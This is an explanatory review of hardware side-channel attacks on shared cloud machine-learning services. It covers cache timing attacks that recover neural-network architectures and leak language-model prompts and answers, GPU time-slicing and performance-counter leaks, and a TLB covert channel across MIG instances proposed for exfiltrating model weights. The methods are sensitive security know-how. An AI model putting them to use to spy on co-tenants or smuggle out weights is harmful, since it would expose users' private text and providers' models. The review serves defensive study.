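# Hardware Side-Channel Attacks on Machine-Learning-as-a-Service Platforms

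## What is a hardware side channel, and what can it expose in shared cloud AI?

A hardware side channel is an unintended signal, such as a computation's running time or power draw, from which an observer can infer something secret about that computation. Even a bug-free program that encrypts its files and checks every password can leak secrets this way if it takes slightly longer on one secret than on another. *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (2024) gives a standard example. Early implementations of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, processed the private key one bit at a time and spent a different amount of time on a one than on a zero. Anyone who timed the operation could work out how many ones the key contained and use that to recover the key.

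Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) means renting out models, or the machines and software to run them, over the internet. In the arrangement described by *Cache Telepathy* (2018), an early paper on hardware side-channel attacks against MLaaS, clients give their models or training data to a provider such as Amazon or Google, which hosts the models, and unvetted outsiders pay to send queries. The term also covers customers who rent a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI computation, and run their own model on it. A tenant is a customer whose workload runs on the provider's hardware, possibly beside other customers' workloads. Sharing keeps expensive machines busy, but it also lets customers with no reason to trust one another run programs close enough together to measure one another.

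In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the designs of two neural networks, a malware detector and an image classifier, from timing measurements on a shared processor. They concluded that hardware side channels are "a practical attack vector against MLaaS". Both networks were small by present standards. Much of cloud AI now consists of language models running on multi-GPU servers, and it is not clear that the conclusion applies to them.

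In a covert channel, two programs that have no permitted way to communicate deliberately use the same kind of signal as a side channel. One makes a piece of hardware busy or idle in a pattern, and the other reads the pattern from its own slowdown. Researchers often build a covert channel to show that a signal exists and to measure how many bits per second it can carry. A working covert channel is only weak evidence that the signal would leak information from a victim who is not cooperating. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a covert channel that carried 20 bits per second between programs on separate GPUs almost without error, but some of the language models tested leaked nothing over the same channel.

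### What a model does while it runs

A neural network is a stack of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W* of weights (the numbers the model learned in training), adds an offset *b* and passes the result through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, the layer performs *m* × *n* multiplications for each input list, regardless of the values inside *W*. A model's architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and their connections, therefore determines how much work the hardware does and in what order. Hong and colleagues relied on this. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications, so the duration of each step narrows down the possible sizes of the corresponding layer.

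Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes the two phases in which they work. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, with large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. In the decoding phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for every token, so memory speed limits the speed of decoding. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at each step, the model keeps intermediate results in the KV ("key-value") cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and can outgrow the GPU's memory, in which case software may keep part of it in the server's main memory and move data back and forth.

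For a model that serves one request at a time, the total running time is roughly

*T* ≈ *T*<sub>prefill</sub> + *n* × *t*<sub>token</sub>

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *t*<sub>token</sub> the time for each. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found such a straight-line relation when they ran 20 prompts through Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

### What tenants share inside one server

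NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a server built for this work. According to NVIDIA, it contains two Intel processors, two terabytes of main memory and eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of its own memory. Its parts are typical, though few clouds rent out slices of this exact machine.

A provider can give tenants different cores on the same processor, but those cores still share a last-level cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. A tenant can time its own reads to tell whether a neighbour has just used or displaced a particular piece of the cache.

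Requests for data that isn't in the cache go to main memory, also called host memory, through a memory controller that queues them. The usual signal here is contention, the slowdown one workload causes another when both need the same hardware resource. A server with two processors has more than one memory controller, so two tenants on the same server may not share one.

PCIe is the standard connection between processors, GPUs and other devices. A GPU can use it to read and write host memory without the processor copying each byte. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses in these requests and confines each GPU to the memory that the system has assigned to it. This protects the contents of memory, but permitted requests from two GPUs can still have to wait behind each other.

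A GPU contains many compute units, a second-level cache and the controllers for its own memory. Tenants share these only if the provider divides the chip among them. Faster links connect GPUs to each other. NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager* guide describes NVLink as a direct connection from one GPU to another and NVSwitch as the component that joins all the GPUs in a server. Models too large for one GPU send intermediate results over these links, and the timing of that traffic reflects the model's structure. Providers can reserve links for a single tenant. NVIDIA offers a partitioning feature for this but advises operators to check that they need it, because the isolation provided by the workload scheduler is "often" sufficient.

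The whole machine shares a power supply. The DGX B300 draws up to about 14.5 kilowatts through twelve supply units, and the current varies with the chips' activity. Tenants may also share software. Containers, packaged programs that run on a shared operating system, use the same GPU driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could detect one tenant's calls to the driver from delays in another's memory operations.

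### Ways of sharing GPUs

The simplest arrangement is to rent out whole GPUs. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes multitenancy in which the provider reserves one or more GPUs in a server for each tenant. Red Hat explains that the IOMMU then limits a GPU to the memory of its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It warns that this does not by itself isolate the links between GPUs. Tenants in this arrangement don't share compute units or GPU memory, but they can still share host memory and power.

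Time slicing lets several programs take turns using one GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for users of a common container-management system, states that this method provides no memory or fault isolation between the programs. According to the Kubernetes project's documentation, workloads may also see "variable performance depending on what else is running on the same GPU". A side-channel attacker could use this variation as a signal of what other programs are doing.

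NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into up to seven instances with separate compute and memory. Each instance has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths between them. NVIDIA tells cloud providers that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients", but that claim is too strong if applied to every part of the chip. On the GH200, a module that joins a processor to a GPU, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a pool of hardware counters that all the instances share. NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but did not consider it a security issue, saying that the leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink.

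A virtual GPU (vGPU) appears to a virtual machine as its own device with a fixed amount of dedicated memory. The provider may divide the physical chip by time slicing, by MIG or, on two recent server cards, by time slicing within a MIG instance. A customer can learn little about protection from the term "time-sliced" alone, because NVIDIA credits time-sliced vGPUs with strong hardware memory isolation, while the plain time slicing in the Kubernetes guide has none.

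Memory isolation stops a tenant from reading a neighbour's data, but it does not ensure timing isolation. A provider can fully isolate memory while the neighbour's activity can still show up as delay. Researchers have published attacks on all three ways of dividing a GPU. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers time slicing, *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) covers MIG, and Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) cover virtual GPUs.

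### From a secret to a signal

Every side-channel attack needs an unbroken chain. The secret has to change how the computation runs, the changed run has to alter something the observer can measure, and the observer has to be able to decode the measurement. Information theory puts a limit on this. If *S* is the secret, *E* the execution and *O* the observation, and the observer sees *S* only through *E*, then

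*I*(*S*; *O*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *E*)

where *I* is the amount of information one quantity carries about another. A better clock or a cleverer decoder can bring the observer closer to the right-hand side but never past it. If the secret leaves the execution unchanged, there is nothing to find.

An observer who can't see a language model's answer may still be able to work out its length from how long the chip stays busy. For example, if a model needs 0.2 seconds to read a prompt and 0.02 seconds to produce each token, and the chip stays busy for 4.2 seconds, the observer can subtract the 0.2 seconds and divide the remaining 4 by 0.02 to find that the answer was 200 tokens long.

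Song and colleagues carried out a version of this from a neighbouring GPU. The victim model's software kept part of its data in host memory, so generating text produced steady memory traffic. The attacker timed reads of its own memory, measured how long they stayed slow, and converted that duration into an answer length using a formula learned from an earlier run of the victim. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths (1 would mean a perfect ordering) when the experimenters fixed the lengths in advance, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model decided for itself when to stop. These results cover only cases where the attacker could tell individual requests apart. Across the three larger models, the full attack worked on only six of nine fresh runs.

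The same researchers' attacks failed in three cases, each at a different point in the chain. They tried to infer whether a model had refused a request, expecting refusals to be short. This failed completely with Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden prompts at full length, so a refusal could not be recognized by a shorter execution. A production-style serving system, which moved data to host memory in bursts, produced no measurable slowdown. When requests came a second or less apart, the slowdowns ran together and the attacker could no longer tell where one answer ended. This last obstacle is serious because a busy commercial service handles many overlapping requests.

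### The secrets and the observers

Researchers have targeted a model's architecture more than any other secret. Companies may spend heavily to find a good architecture. Hong and colleagues cite a design search that took almost 40,000 GPU hours, and they reconstructed the architecture found by a different search in 12 processor hours. Knowing the architecture also makes other attacks easier, including attempts to recover the weights. When a language model's design is published, an attacker has less to gain from recovering it and may instead try to identify which model a tenant is running. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell 20 models apart with up to 94% accuracy.

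Weights are harder to get. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that channels based on shared processor or GPU resources leak only structure, because the values of the weights usually do not affect how the model executes. The right-hand side of the inequality above is then close to zero. However, some specialised AI chips skip zeros to save work, so the amount of data they move does depend on the values. Power draw depends on them too. The number of weights is a further obstacle, since a large model has billions of them, whereas a cryptographic key is commonly 128 or 256 bits long. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that the many units computing in parallel blur one another's signals.

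An observer may learn the length of users' prompts and outputs, whether the model refused, or what broad category the content falls into. Even the category can be sensitive, since it reveals the diagnosis when a network sorts medical images by disease.

One possible attacker is a co-tenant, who runs a program on the same physical machine or chip as the victim. This is called co-location. Such an attacker may need no special privileges; the one in Song and colleagues' experiments could run ordinary GPU code and read a clock. Whether an attacker can get placed on the same machine as a chosen victim in a commercial cloud is a separate question. An ordinary customer can attack without co-location, using only an account and a way to time the service's responses. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, lists an attack that recovered the number of layers in a network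 from timing alone.

The operator of the machine, or anyone else with physical access, can attach probes and read internal sensors. Tenants who do not trust the operator can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, divide attackers into physical and remote. This is a reasonable starting point, but the two categories do not correspond neatly to particular channels. Measuring power, for example, does not always require physical access. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power through a software monitoring interface, and others in which a tenant built a sensor inside a shared FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure.

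| Channel | Who can observe it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Processor caches | Co-tenant on the same processor | Architecture |
| GPU scheduling, caches, address translation and driver | Co-tenant on the same GPU | Which model is running, its architecture, the amount of text it processes |
| Host memory, PCIe and GPU-to-GPU links | Co-tenant on another GPU in the same server | When a model is active, output length, sometimes refusals |
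| Power draw, electromagnetic emissions, memory-bus traffic | Operator or person with physical access; a co-tenant where a power sensor is within reach | Architecture; weights and inputs under favourable conditions |
| Response time | Ordinary customer | Number of layers; whether the service has already processed similar text, if customers share a KV cache |
| Memory contents exposed by a hardware flaw | Co-tenant | Weights, prompts and outputs themselves |

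The entries describe what is possible in principle or in a laboratory, under conditions that vary widely from row to row. In the last row, the attacker obtains the data directly instead of inferring it, so this is not strictly a side channel.

### Model theft and sabotage by other means

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on its answers. This requires no hardware access or timing measurements, so removing every side channel would not prevent it. The attacker can combine the two methods by using a side channel to learn the model's architecture, then training a substitute with the same architecture.

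Other attacks corrupt a computation. Rowhammer flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and Lee and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-chosen flips can reduce a network to random guessing. An attacker needs full knowledge of the model to choose them well. Mohammadi and colleagues count deliberate fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack, while Lee and colleagues treat it separately, as a threat to a computation's integrity rather than its confidentiality. The second classification is more useful here because the defences differ, but bit flips may also threaten confidentiality. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite recent work in which flips in GPU memory corrupted the tables that control access to it and gave the attacker higher privileges. A tenant with such privileges may be able to read a neighbour's weights or prompts directly, without decoding a signal.

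## What did the cache attacks on neural networks show?

A processor reads data from its cache roughly ten times faster than from main memory, so a tenant can detect a neighbour's activity by timing its own reads. From 2018, researchers used these timings to recover the architectures of neural networks and, later, text from language models. They relied on two techniques, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, which make different assumptions about what the attacker and victim share.

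### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Flush+Reload works only if the attacker and the victim share some memory. Programs on the same operating system often do, because the system usually keeps a single copy of a software library's code in memory for all the programs that use it. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits briefly, then measures how long it takes to read. A fast read means that the victim has run the code in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache. The attacker learns which function the victim called and when, and can locate the code to within one cache line (64 bytes on a typical Intel or AMD chip).

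Virtual machines do not normally share libraries in this way. They share memory only if the provider's software merges identical pages to save space, a technique called page deduplication.

Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. A cache consists of many small sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set can hold it. The attacker fills a set with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data back. Here a slow read indicates activity, because the victim's data has pushed out some of the attacker's. The method is imprecise because many addresses share each set, and the attacker learns only that the victim used one of them.

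### From matrix sizes to layer sizes

*Cache Telepathy* exploits how processors multiply matrices. A mathematical library such as OpenBLAS cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public, so an attacker who counts the blocks can work out the size of the matrix. Suppose a block has 100 rows and the attacker sees five passes, of which the last two each take 60% as long as the others. OpenBLAS divides the remaining rows evenly between the last two passes, so the matrix has 3 × 100 + 2 × 60 = 420 rows.

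A convolutional layer, the main component of most image classifiers of that period, slides a set of small square filters across an image. Each filter produces one output channel, a filtered version of the image. Software does this as a single matrix multiplication, with each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the image as a column of the other. A layer whose filter matrix has 128 rows therefore has 128 filters.

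The width of the filters comes from the input matrix. Each of its columns has to hold a patch *R* pixels wide and *R* pixels high from every one of the *D* channels that the previous layer produced. The matrix therefore has *D* × *R*² rows, and

*R* = √(rows of the input matrix ÷ *D*)

If the previous layer has 64 output channels and the input matrix has 576 rows, the filters are √(576 ÷ 64) = 3 pixels wide.

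When a matrix is less than two blocks long, the attacker gets only a range of possible sizes. Because filter widths must be whole numbers, often only one size in that range is possible. For one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the attack narrowed the number of rows only to between 68 and 384. The measured output of the previous layer was 118 channels. A filter width of 1 gives 118 rows, which is within the range, but a width of 2 gives 472, which is not. The attack also revealed shortcuts, connections that skip over layers, because the software adds two results where a shortcut ends, and this lengthens the pause before the next multiplication.

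For VGG-16, another well-known image classifier, the attack cut the number of candidate architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. The starting number depends heavily on which layers one counts. The researchers allowed 352 possible settings for each convolutional layer, and in 2018 they counted all 13 layers. The 2020 version of *Cache Telepathy* gives a starting figure of 5.4 × 10¹² for the same network, which is 352⁵ and suggests that they now counted only its five distinct kinds of convolutional layer. The final 16 is more informative, since an attacker could train 16 candidates and keep the best.

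ResNet-50 was harder to identify. The attack left 512 candidate architectures when the victim used OpenBLAS and 6,144 when it used Intel's own library, which treats small matrices differently. The tests ran on a four-core workstation rather than in a cloud, and the attacker and victim shared an operating system. The researchers showed that Prime+Probe could track a matrix multiplication and considered it as accurate as Flush+Reload, but they used Flush+Reload to get their results on whole networks.

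### Known networks and new ones

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, monitored a higher level of the software. Developers usually build networks with a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which has a separate function for each type of layer. The team's attack, DeepRecon, uses Flush+Reload to record which of these functions run and in what order.

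By observing a single run, the attack could count a network's attributes (layers and other operations) with few errors. Over ten such runs, it averaged 1.1 errors in counting the 62 attributes of VGG19 and 2.3 errors in counting the 173 attributes of ResNet50. These figures come from the paper's table of results; its running text has 2.6 and 3.1. The team then trained simple classifiers to recognise 13 known networks from the counts. The best classifier made no mistakes, and the average accuracy was 90%.

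However, all 13 designs were public, so none was one a company would be keeping secret. The team also used its knowledge of the standard blocks in VGG and ResNet networks to put the layers together.

In 2020, Hong and colleagues reconstructed two unfamiliar designs: MalConv, a malware detector, and ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier whose architecture came from an automated search. They again recorded the sequence of operations with Flush+Reload, but this time they also used the duration of each operation. They did the reconstruction in two stages.

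The first stage generates candidate networks. A recorded sequence is a flat list of operations, while a real network may split into branches that later rejoin. When the list contains an operation that multiplies two intermediate results, the attacker knows that two branches meet there but not where they split. The algorithm therefore constructs every network consistent with the list, which produced 20 candidates for MalConv.

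The second stage eliminated all but one of the 20 candidates. The attacker measures beforehand how long each type of operation takes at many different sizes, and uses these measurements to estimate the sizes in the victim's network. Starting from the input, the algorithm then checks whether the sizes fit together from one layer to the next. MalConv takes in a file of up to two million bytes and returns a single number, so any candidate with a different output shape is wrong.

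ProxylessNAS-CPU has too many layers for this to work directly. Automated searches tend to build networks from repeated blocks, so the team looked for short, recurring sequences of operations and used them to build 180,224 candidates. They then used the timing measurements and the number of calls to the mathematical library to rule out all but one. In one layer, for example, the attacker saw 143 calls, which suggested 142 or 144 channels because designers normally choose even numbers. The true number was 144. Both reconstructions matched the originals exactly.

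The team compares 12 processor hours for the second reconstruction with 40,000 GPU hours of search, which overstates how much work the attack saves. The search that produced ProxylessNAS-CPU reportedly took 200 GPU hours. The 40,000 hours were for the search that produced an earlier network, NASNet. The team included them because, they say, ProxylessNAS started from a network of that kind, but elsewhere in the paper they say it started from MobileNetV2. Even compared with 200 GPU hours, the attack saves a lot of work, but the factor is much smaller.

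### How far the 2020 result supports the claim about MLaaS

The attack by Hong and colleagues required the attacker and the victim to use the same version of the same framework and share its code in memory. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker also had to know the search space, meaning the types of layer the search could choose from and the maximum number of operations in a block. The timing tables had to come from matching hardware and software. The team argued, reasonably, that cloud customers mostly use standard frameworks on uniform machines, but they ran the experiments on a single host with a small Intel processor and an 8-megabyte shared cache. They relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker could get onto the victim's machine.

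Hong and colleagues also maintained that the attack would work against a victim using GPUs, because the framework calls the same functions on the CPU before passing the computation to the GPU, but they did not measure this. The attack may well still reveal the order of the layers, but it is more doubtful that it would reveal their sizes. The reconstruction of ProxylessNAS-CPU depended on counting calls inside a mathematical library that runs on the CPU, and Hong and colleagues had noted in 2018 that this kind of detail does not carry over to other hardware. PyTorch also normally queues work for the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so the gaps between function calls need not match the time each layer takes.

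The experiments show that a processor cache can reveal a complete and unfamiliar architecture under favourable conditions. Calling this a "practical attack vector against MLaaS" overstates the results, because none of the studies included an attack on a commercial service or measurements of a victim on a GPU.

In *NASPY*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) similarly objected that the 2020 attack needed identical framework versions and accurate size estimates, and that the reconstructed network was too small and simple to represent automated design. Their attack uses Flush+Reload on the mathematical library underneath the framework, so it works against any framework, including a customised one, that calls that library. A neural network replaces most of the manual analysis. The team trained it on recordings from 10,000 randomly generated networks to translate cache activity into a sequence of operations.

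In tests on 30 networks from three search methods, the attack predicted about 3.2% of operations incorrectly and recovered most layer settings correctly about 98% of the time. Random noise in 30% of the recording raised the error rate to 11.5%.

The cache did not reveal how the operations were connected. To recover the exact connections, the team assumed an attacker with physical access who could record addresses on the memory bus. But they also found that the exact connections had little effect on accuracy, so an attacker who only wants a good model does not need an exact copy. When they kept the recovered operations and connected them at random, the resulting networks classified 96.4% to 96.8% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test with small pictures, compared with 96.8% for the original. On the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

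### Why text leaks when weights do not

None of these attacks recovered a network's weights or inputs. To check whether this was possible, Hong and colleagues changed the weights and inputs in a 2018 study and recorded which lines of code ran, and the same lines ran every time. Standard matrix multiplication reads its entries in a fixed order, so the addresses a cache attack can observe do not depend on the values. The team suspected that this was a general limit on cache attacks that monitor a network's code.

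The embedding step in a language model works differently, because the memory address it reads depends on the secret token. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a number, and the model stores a table with one row, called an embedding, for each token. To process token number *t*, the model needs row *t*. This is also equivalent to a matrix multiplication, in which the table is multiplied by a list containing a one in position *t* and zeros everywhere else. Carrying out the full multiplication would read every row, so an observer would learn nothing about *t*, but nearly all of the work would be multiplying by zero. Real software therefore skips the multiplication and reads row *t* directly.

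Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an attack on this lookup in *I Know What You Said*. They assumed that a spy program, disguised as an ordinary application, is running on a computer where someone runs a language model privately. The spy program opens the same model file as the victim. The operating system keeps one copy of the file's contents in memory for both, which gives the attacker the shared memory that Flush+Reload requires. The attack leaks answers as well as prompts, because the model also looks up each token it generates in the table.

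The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, so the attacker gets the prompt's tokens out of order, but gets the answer's tokens in order. The team trained language models to fill in missed tokens, remove false ones and restore the prompt's order.

Across five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights, the recovered answers matched the originals at 94.8% on a character-by-character measure, and the recovered prompts at 82.7%. Prompts of around 200 tokens were much harder to recover, and in the worst case the match fell to 32%. The team also reported 98% similarity in meaning for prompts, but much of that similarity arises because a prompt can usually be guessed from its answer. In a separate test, they guessed the prompt from the recovered answer alone, without any cache data about the prompt, and still scored 91.5%, against 96.9% with the cache data.

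The attack failed against Hugging Face Transformers when the framework performed the lookup on a GPU. A separate graphics card has its own caches, which a program on the CPU cannot examine in this way. Researchers disagree about how often this protects people. Gao and colleagues succeeded against nine of ten frameworks that used a GPU for the rest of the model, because those nine left the lookup to the CPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, counter that the lookup table commonly stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there.

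Doing the lookup on a GPU does not hide it if the GPU shares a cache with the processor, as it does on Apple's M1 chip. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, worked out how the M1 assigns addresses to the sets of this shared cache, then used Prime+Probe from the processor to follow the GPU's lookups. They recovered up to 94.8% of the keywords in prompts and up to 88.9% of the tokens in answers. The models they attacked, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, are very small.

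Weiss and colleagues attacked a different table. A language model outputs a series of token numbers, and software on the processor looks up the text for each in this table, even when the model itself runs entirely on a GPU. The table is private to the victim's program, so Flush+Reload cannot monitor it. To detect when a lookup was about to start, the team instead used Flush+Reload on the shared code that performs it. They then used Prime+Probe to see which part of the cache the lookup touched.

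The signal is extremely coarse because hundreds or thousands of tokens share each cache set. The cache the team observed has 64 sets, while the two models they attacked have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. From one lookup, a classifier identified the right token less than 1% of the time. To use context from surrounding tokens, the team grouped similar observations into 64 symbols and trained a language model to translate strings of symbols into plausible English.

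In controlled tests on general conversation, an AI judge rated 26% to 62% of the reconstructed openings as having the same meaning as the original. The rate was 30% in the most realistic test, against OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that ran a small model locally. The judge was lenient. In one success reported in the paper, a sentence about symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome was reconstructed as one about cyanobacteria and fungi, which would not help an eavesdropper find out someone's illness.

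The attacker also has to run on the same physical core as the victim and train on the particular running copy of the program, which takes 250 specially chosen queries or several thousand ordinary ones. Restarting the program makes that training useless.

Some steps other than lookups also depend on the text. Weiss and colleagues describe an earlier attack, MoEcho, on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The choice of sub-network varies with the text and leaves a large trace in memory, though the multiplications inside a sub-network may reveal nothing. MoEcho needed access to performance counters on the GPU, or shared memory pages containing the sub-networks.

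The Gao, Weiss and Xu teams all ran their tests on personal computers or personal-computer chips. Some of their assumptions are much easier to meet there than in a cloud, particularly that both parties can open the same model file and that the attacker can query a program while spying on it. The tests do show that attacks failed to recover inputs from image classifiers because of how those networks compute. Programs that use secret data to decide which address to read lack that protection.

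### What a stolen architecture is worth

Hong and colleagues regarded architectures as trade secrets, which makes sense for a company that has paid for a long architecture search. A thief who steals an architecture without its weights still has to train the model. Training is cheap for an image classifier of the size they studied, but it is the main expense of building a large language model.

The experiments with *NASPY* give a rough idea of how much accuracy a thief gains by stealing a small network's design. Completely random designs averaged 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.5% on CIFAR-100, about 5 and 9 percentage points below the original. Those gaps are the most a thief could gain, and the gain would be smaller in practice because the thief could use a good published design instead of a random one.

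Many language models have public architectures. All five models that Gao and colleagues attacked, from Meta, Google, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, can be downloaded with their weights, so anyone can read their architectures from the files. An attack that reveals a model's architecture could still harm a company that keeps its design secret.

*Cache Telepathy* points out that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker recover its weights and use existing methods to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) proposes that owners use the same leak to check whether someone else's service is running a copy of their design.

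Many companies take a public model, keep most of its weights and retrain only the last few layers for their own purpose. This makes their models easier to steal. In 2018 Hong and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who recognises the public model through the cache can download most of the company's weights, even though the cache reveals none of them. By watching the training as well, the attacker can find out which layers the company left unchanged, and with some knowledge of the training data can then train substitutes for the rest.

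## What leaks between tenants on the same GPU?

A tenant who shares a GPU with a victim can measure the victim's work more directly than one who shares only the CPU. What an attacker learns depends largely on how the provider divides the GPU among tenants.

### Performance counters

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, presented what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between programs on a GPU. They considered three sources of information: a function that reports how much GPU memory is free, the timing of the spying program's own operations, and performance counters. Performance counters are hardware tallies of events such as memory reads and cache hits, which programmers use to find out what slows their code. When two programs compete for the same hardware, each affects the other's counts, so a spy can read the counters to learn about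 its neighbour.

In the attack on a neural network, the spy and the victim were both ordinary programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general-purpose computing on GPUs. According to Kim and colleagues, the attack recovered the number of neurons in a small benchmark network. The paper's summary refers to the network's "internal parameters", which could be taken to mean its weights.

Naghibijouybari's team used these totals because they thought finer measurements would fail. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and has small caches, so a spy whose data is pushed out of the cache can hardly tell which thread did it. Threads also run in groups that execute the same instruction together. If threads in a group take different sides of a branch, the whole group steps through both, which hides the choice from an observer. The team called cache attacks like Prime+Probe "virtually impossible"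 on GPUs, but later work overturned this judgement.

NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. *Leaky DNN* (Wei et al., 2020) got around the restriction. According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker installed an older, unpatched driver in a virtual machine and read the counters there while another virtual machine on the same GPU trained a network. The paper's subtitle describes a "context-switching" side channel, meaning one based on the GPU switching between programs, but the attack still relied on performance counters to observe it. The attack inferred design settings of three networks, including the image classifier VGG16.

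A driver restriction on reading counters offers little protection if tenants can choose their own driver version. The restriction also has to cover every counter. *NVBleed* (2025), which describes an attack on the links between GPUs, found that ordinary users could still read counters for traffic on those links.

### Waiting times under time slicing

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, the attack by Kim and colleagues, needs no performance counters. On the cards they tested, a program's turn on the GPU lasted at most about 2 milliseconds. A program with less work to do gave up the GPU sooner, so the length of each turn reveals information about the work.

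The attacker runs an empty loop that needs slightly more than one turn to finish. The loop runs until its turn expires, waits while the victim runs, and then completes. The measured time is roughly

*T* ≈ *T*<sub>alone</sub> + *v* + *c*

where *T*<sub>alone</sub> is the time the loop takes on an idle GPU, *v* is the length of the victim's turn and *c* is a measurement overhead of about 0.2 milliseconds. If the loop takes 2.5 milliseconds alone and 3.2 milliseconds beside the victim, the victim ran for about 0.5 milliseconds. By repeating the measurement, the attacker gets a series of turn lengths that follows the victim's sequence of operations. The loop barely uses memory, so the attack does not depend on competition for a cache or a memory controller.

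The signal is less clear when one of the victim's operations lasts longer than a single turn on the GPU. The GPU then splits the operation, and the attacker may observe either the first part, which fills the whole turn, or the remainder.

The team tested the attack on their own computer with three consumer graphics cards released between 2018 and 2022. The victim trained one of 20 well-known image classifiers, and the attacker used a neural network to identify the classifier from the turn lengths. The average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 94.4%. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same pictures the attacker had used to prepare and 94.0% when the pictures were different, so the turn lengths seem to depend mainly on the network's design.

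In what the paper calls "model recovery", the attacker only picks a name from a list of 20 candidates. The cache attack by Hong and colleagues reconstructed unfamiliar networks, which is harder. Other programs on the GPU also interfere with the attack. With one to three running in the background, the score fell to 86% if the attacker had prepared with the same number running. If the number had changed, the score averaged 68% and fell as low as 50%. Guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time, so even at 50% the attacker learns something about which model is running.

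These experiments all targeted training, which repeats the same steps and so gives the attacker many chances to observe them. A model answering users' requests may be harder to recognise. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said such leaks are difficult to remove entirely without a significant loss of performance. It recommended isolating highly sensitive work with MIG or confidential computing.

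*Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) showed that the GPU's data cache can also leak information between programs that take turns running. Ordinary workloads touch nearly every part of the cache during a single turn, so the researchers had to measure how heavily the victim used each part, not just whether it did. They did this without a clock. They identified websites and recovered keystrokes from an on-screen keyboard, but did not attack an AI model.

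### Address translation

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU converts into physical ones. The conversion tables are in memory and have several levels, so each lookup takes several slow reads. To avoid most of these reads, the GPU keeps recent conversions in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). NVIDIA's GPUs have three levels of TLB. In the data-centre chips that support MIG, each pair of compute units has its own first-level TLBs, a larger cluster of units shares a second-level TLB, and the whole chip shares the third.

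Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG's separate memory paths do not extend to the third-level TLB. This TLB had the same properties when measured from inside a MIG instance as on the undivided chip. They also confirmed that a program in one instance could push out another instance's entries. Timing makes this easy to detect, because a memory access took fewer than 850 clock cycles when a TLB held the address translation and usually more than 1,250 when none did.

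The team used this to build a covert channel between instances. The sender pushes entries out of one half of the third-level TLB to send a zero and out of the other half to send a one. The receiver times its own memory accesses to see which half has lost its entries.

They also tested the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial cloud provider, where they registered several accounts and got three of their own tenants onto one A100 GPU. The channel carried about 31,000 bits per second with a 0.2% error rate, or 25,000 bits per second with a 0.5% error rate when the sending tenant was also training an image classifier. Training by the third tenant made almost no difference.

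The researchers suggest that malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework could use such a channel to leak a trained model. At 25,000 bits per second, one gigabyte of weights would take nearly four days. That may be fast enough to steal a small model, and passwords and encryption keys would take well under a second, but a large model would take months or years.

The channel has little noise because ordinary programs seldom need the third-level TLB. A second-level TLB has 2,048 entries, each of which can cover 16 memory pages of 2 megabytes, so together they cover

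2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

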